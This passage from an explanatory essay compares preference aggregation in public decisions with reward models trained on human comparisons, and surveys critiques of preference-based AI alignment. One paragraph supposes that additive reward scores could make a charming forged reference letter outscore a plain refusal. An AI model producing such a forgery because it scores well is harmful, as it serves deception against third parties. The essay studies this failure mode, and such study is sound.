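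This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that officials should ignore costs, but Sagoff doesn't have to hold that view. Because of its budget, the town has to rank its options, but it needn't do so by adding up what households would pay. Councillors could look at the costs, listen to people's reasons and vote. Their decision would imply a price, but that price would be a result of the decision and couldn't have justified it. The survey also gives a household that offers £60 six times as much influence as one that offers £10, even if the second is poorer and cares more. In a vote, the two would have equal influence, but so would a household that hardly cares at all.

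### Fitting one score to many comparisons

Developers of AI systems also turn people's judgements into numbers. A language model is a program that learns to predict how a piece of text continues, which doesn't by itself make it a helpful or honest assistant. So developers often train it further on human comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second program, called a reward model, then learns to give each answer a score r that fits the raters' choices. The usual assumption is that

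P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is Luce's rule for choice frequencies, with exp(r) in place of v. If raters pick A over B three times as often as the reverse, the gap between the scores of A and B is ln 3, or about 1.1. If they pick B over C twice as often as the reverse, the gap between B and C is ln 2, or about 0.7. The two gaps add up to 1.8, so raters should pick A over C six times as often as the reverse. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Some newer methods use the comparisons without a separate reward model.

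Suppose three in four raters prefer a brisk answer to a chatty one, and three in four prefer an answer that refuses to forge a reference letter to one that forges it. Both score gaps are 1.1, although the first reflects a taste and the second, for most raters, a moral judgement. If the effects of different features add up, a forged letter charming enough to gain 1.5 will outscore a plain refusal. The objection that one scale makes grave and trivial choices differ only in degree is more serious here than it was for the engineer, because the developers use the scores to decide what the system will do. A reward model can learn that charm doesn't make up for forgery, but only if the raters' choices show it.

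Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the whole approach, which they call preferentist. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, that some values can't be compared on one scale, and that expected utility theory can't tell us which preferences are acceptable. Behaviour isn't enough to establish what people prefer either. They cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's result that even favouring simpler explanations can't rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences.

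One proposal is that an AI system should meet normative standards suited to its social role, negotiated and agreed by the people it affects, instead of maximising the satisfaction of preferences. For example, a client might want a tax assistant to hide some of his income. A system that maximised the satisfaction of his preferences would help him, but one that met the standards of a good tax adviser would refuse. The proposal fits roles with established duties best. A general-purpose assistant has no long professional tradition, and people who disagree about morality will also disagree about what a good assistant should do.

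In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose changing how AI developers represent values. They argue that preferences mix values with addictions, fads and social pressure, and leave out people's reasons. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation because free speech helps people find the truth, and another ranks moderation higher because it protects people's dignity. A preference model records only the opposite rankings, so the dispute looks like a difference in taste. Written principles, which some developers now also use, can state reasons, but Edelman and colleagues think unstructured text doesn't support reliable reasoning about them.

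Edelman and colleagues recommend "thick models of value", which would represent how values support one another and restrict what can count as a value. If a user asked for help with his health, an assistant using such a model might learn that he wanted vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. They admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Someone must also decide which concerns are legitimate values, much as Broome's limits on redescription required a judgement about which distinctions matter. Edelman and colleagues argue that removing distorted preferences from the data requires such judgements too.

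A literature review supports part of their complaint. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. They also warn that when researchers replace human raters with AI judges, people may lose opportunities to contest the values that a system learns. But the review's sample overstates how much the field relies on preferences. The reviewers chose from papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cited at least one of four influential works, all about training systems on human preferences or closely related methods.

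Comparisons are practical for developers because people can often compare two things when they can't score either. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), one of those four works, Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons of short video clips. It would have been very hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but people could see which of two attempts was better. Comparisons also avoid the problem that one rater's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5.

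People don't always agree, even about which of a model's answers is better. When Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to follow instructions in 2022, their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Collecting more comparisons will average out disagreements caused by carelessness. But if the disagreements are moral, averaging will give the majority's view a higher score without anyone having considered the minority's reasons.

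The case for comparisons is also compatible with much of the criticism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that developers confuse judgements about a particular norm with people's overall preferences. A rater can say which of two answers is more honest even if she likes the other one more. Developers could therefore collect comparisons under separate standards and decide openly how to combine them, for instance by ruling out answers that involve forgery before comparing the rest on charm.
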